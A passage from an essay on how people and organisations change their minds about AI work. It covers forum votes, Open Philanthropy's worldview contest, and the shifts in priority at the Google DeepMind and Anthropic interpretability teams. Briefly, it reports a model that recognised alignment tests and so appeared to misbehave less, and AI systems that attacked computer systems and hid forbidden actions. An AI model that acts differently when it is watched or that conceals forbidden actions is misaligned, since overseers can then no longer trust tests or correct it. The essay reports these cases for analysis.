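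The true share could be higher or lower. Some people probably read several posts before they first voted, so the forum recorded only where they ended up. Others may have changed their minds without returning to move their marker. It is also unclear what persuaded the people who did move. Only 30 people named a post that had influenced them, and the post with the second-highest score was Tremlett's own announcement of the event.

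Counting individual voters' moves, as the forum did, is more informative than comparing totals. If two-thirds of voters agree with a statement and 10% of each side switch, agreement falls only from 66.7% to 63.3%, even though a tenth of all voters changed sides. The drop might also make it look as if the minority had better arguments, when it only had more people to win over.

A later debate week came closer to a choice between projects. Tremlett (2025) explains in *Discussion Thread* that people voted on whether it is better to work on reducing the chance of extinction or on improving the futures in which humanity survives. The forum showed each commenter's first and latest votes next to their comment, so readers could see who had changed position and read their reasons. But people give up nothing by voting, and the question did not cover whether either kind of work does harm. The only effect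 on funding that Tremlett reported from the 2024 event was that one organisation asked for the voting data to help with its fundraising.

### Paying for counterarguments

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had more at stake than forum voters because its beliefs about AI affected its grants. In 2019 it was setting up a team to investigate those beliefs. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, sums them up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In 2023 it held a contest for essays that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, was one of the 135 entries but didn't win.

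According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the contest's judges looked for considerations that changed their own beliefs. The six winners shared $225,000. One used interest rates to argue that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another argued that AI is very unlikely to deceive its trainers by default. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, and called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's own views.

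When a reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's mind, Schukraft replied that the organization had no single view, and that even the judges' views hadn't collectively moved "a ton". Another reader asked which estimates had changed and why, but got no answer in the thread. The announcement doesn't name any grant that Open Philanthropy made or withheld as a result of the contest.

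The contest's best-documented effect is that the funder paid people who disagreed with its views. Individual judges may still have changed their minds about particular points. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers couldn't tell which arguments the judges found useful and which they rejected, and he expected most of the effort to go to waste. The judges could have avoided this confusion by publishing their probabilities before and after reading each winning essay. The 2026 contest on cluelessness ended in much the same way, as critics won prizes but the judges hardly changed their minds.

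### Two interpretability teams change direction

The clearest documented change of direction came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and experiments strongly influenced it. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each component would match a recognisable concept, which would make almost everything else in interpretability easier.

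The team then looked for a test that would show whether to carry on. It reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with hard problems one day, they should already let researchers do something that would be difficult without them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose detecting harmful requests, including some disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data. They thought a detector built from a few recognisable components might work better on new tricks than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's raw activity.

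The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using one component couldn't fit its own training examples. A detector using about 20 components could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

In March 2025 the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results wouldn't have been enough to justify this, but other groups had been disappointed too. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match autoencoders even at jobs that had seemed to suit them, such as spotting poor-quality data. (Two members of the Google DeepMind team were also authors of that paper, so it wasn't entirely separate evidence.)

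The team changed its mind about whether sparse autoencoders would transform interpretability. It still thought they were useful for some purposes and that other people should keep studying them, but it suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The team had revised its view of which project was better, and it never suggested that the research did harm.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would now choose problems that bear directly on making AGI go well and measure its progress on tasks with a clear result. The team was disappointed by how little the ambitious work had achieved, and thought newer models had made more useful questions possible to study.

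Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that an experiment at Anthropic also influenced the team. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, but only because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The best method needed only one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't beat it. So a partial and fairly crude understanding of the model was enough to repair a safety test.

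Argument also played some part, since the team credited other researchers' thinking with helping it reach its conclusions. But a counterargument after the announcement didn't reverse the decision. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic wrote that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The critic's example was Newton, who could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, least of all before he had worked it out. The team already accepted that ambitious work might succeed with more time, but thought an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. A few famous successes don't show otherwise, because they leave out the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere.

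A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move, from trying to understand models fully towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey (2026) gives in *Interpretability team priorities update* is that the company's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, so people could learn less from reading its output. Another is that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to find out why. These reasons are a measurement and a series of incidents, much like the ones that led OpenAI to pause training in 2026.

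Both teams gave their reasons after deciding, when it's easy to make a decision look more orderly than it was. Even so, Google DeepMind's test of autoencoders is close to what crux-mapping recommends. The team worked out what would be true if its hopes were justified, tested for it, and shifted its effort when the results were negative. It could make that change partly because the people who ran the experiment also decided what they worked on next.

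### Why a new belief may change nothing

A belief often changes without crossing the break-even point. The hypothetical project at the end of the previous section would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and it was worth doing if the risk was above 0.5%. The lowest range in the Harvard survey was "under 5%". Everyone who chose one of the other six ranges should have supported that project before Soares spoke, so raising their estimates couldn't have changed their decision.

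A person can also change their mind about whether a project helps or harms without changing what they should do. Suppose Priya, a hypothetical employee of an AI company, used to think her team's project was worth +10 and now thinks it is worth −10. If she resigned, the company would hire someone nearly as good, and the project would shrink by only 5%, which is worth +0.5. If she stays, she expects to persuade her colleagues to make changes worth +1. By her estimates, staying is better even though the project is harmful. Her choice depends on how easily the company can replace her and how much influence she has, and knowing that the project is harmful doesn't settle either question. An employee who likes their salary can easily overestimate that influence.

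Skills also limit people's choices. A researcher who has spent five years studying the insides of models can move much more easily to another problem that needs the same skills than to a job in government. Google DeepMind recommends that researchers choose problems partly by what they are unusually good at, and its own team kept its skills when it changed its goal. This is sensible, but people who lose confidence in one approach will usually move to a neighbouring one, even if they think the best work is elsewhere.

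Many people also need someone else's agreement before they can act. A junior researcher who no longer believes in a method may still have a supervisor who does, and a grant that pays for nothing else. Funders can be bound by earlier commitments. Open Philanthropy's support for the Forecasting Research Institute covered three years, and a funder that changes its mind in the first year of such a grant may have to wait for the renewal to act on it. If a grant needs three votes from a panel of five and has four, one member can change sides without affecting the result. Anyone trying to change the decision should therefore find out which members are undecided before looking for cruxes.

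### Changing the project instead

People can also change a decision without agreeing on the disputed belief. Lena and Omar, who mapped their argument about a law on publishing AI failures, disagreed only about whether the law would make companies look less hard for failures. But Omar's objection also depended on a second claim, that nobody else would find the most dangerous faults in time.

They could leave the first claim unsettled and make the second one false by adding a clause that gives outside testers access to every company's models. If the testers find the faults in time, the objection no longer counts for either of them, and Omar's total rises from −1 to +4, the same as Lena's. If the testing has drawbacks worth −1, they both end up at +3. Lena may accept the drop from +4 if the law can't pass without people like Omar.

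The claim that two people disagree about may be the hardest one to do anything about, so it helps to look for another claim that the objection depends on. But a redesign can create a new crux. Lena and Omar might now disagree about whether the testers would be competent or would leak what they learned. The redesigned project must also keep enough of its benefit that the original supporters still want it.

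Google DeepMind made its plan less dependent on the disputed question of when AGI will arrive. The team especially values work that would be useful if AGI came within two to five years. It also thinks research with quick feedback makes faster progress, which would be a reason to work this way even if AGI were 20 years away. Either reason is enough to support much of the plan, so colleagues who disagree about timing can still work on it together. Someone who expects AGI late and thinks great discoveries need years of undirected curiosity would still object.

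For such objectors, the team offers a partial compromise. It allows curiosity-driven exploratory research but limits it to a set period, aiming for two weeks. The researchers then look for a task that would test what they think they have found, and if there isn't one, they move on. Someone who doubts the value of curiosity can accept risking two weeks on it more easily than five years. The team also published its views on which problems to work on separately from its advice on how to work, so that readers could accept one and reject the other.

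### A trial nobody has reported

None of the studies covered so far randomly assigned people to map their cruxes and then recorded which projects they chose. The changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were real decisions, but nobody can observe what the teams would have done without the experiments or the incidents.

A trial could recruit people who advise funders and pair those who disagree about a real project. Half the pairs would spend an afternoon mapping their cruxes, and the other half would discuss the project for the same time however they liked. Each person would then divide a sum of real money between the project and some alternatives, with the option of giving the project nothing. The researchers would record the same choice before the session and again six months later, along with any grants the advisers had recommended.

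Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose a pair's ordinary discussion leads to a changed decision 10% of the time and crux-mapping doubles that to 20%. The researchers would need about 200 pairs in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to decide what counts as success, because a technique that changes more decisions isn't useful if the new decisions are no better. To check this, they could choose some projects whose disputed effects can be measured within a year, then see which half moved more money toward the projects that helped and away from those that harmed.
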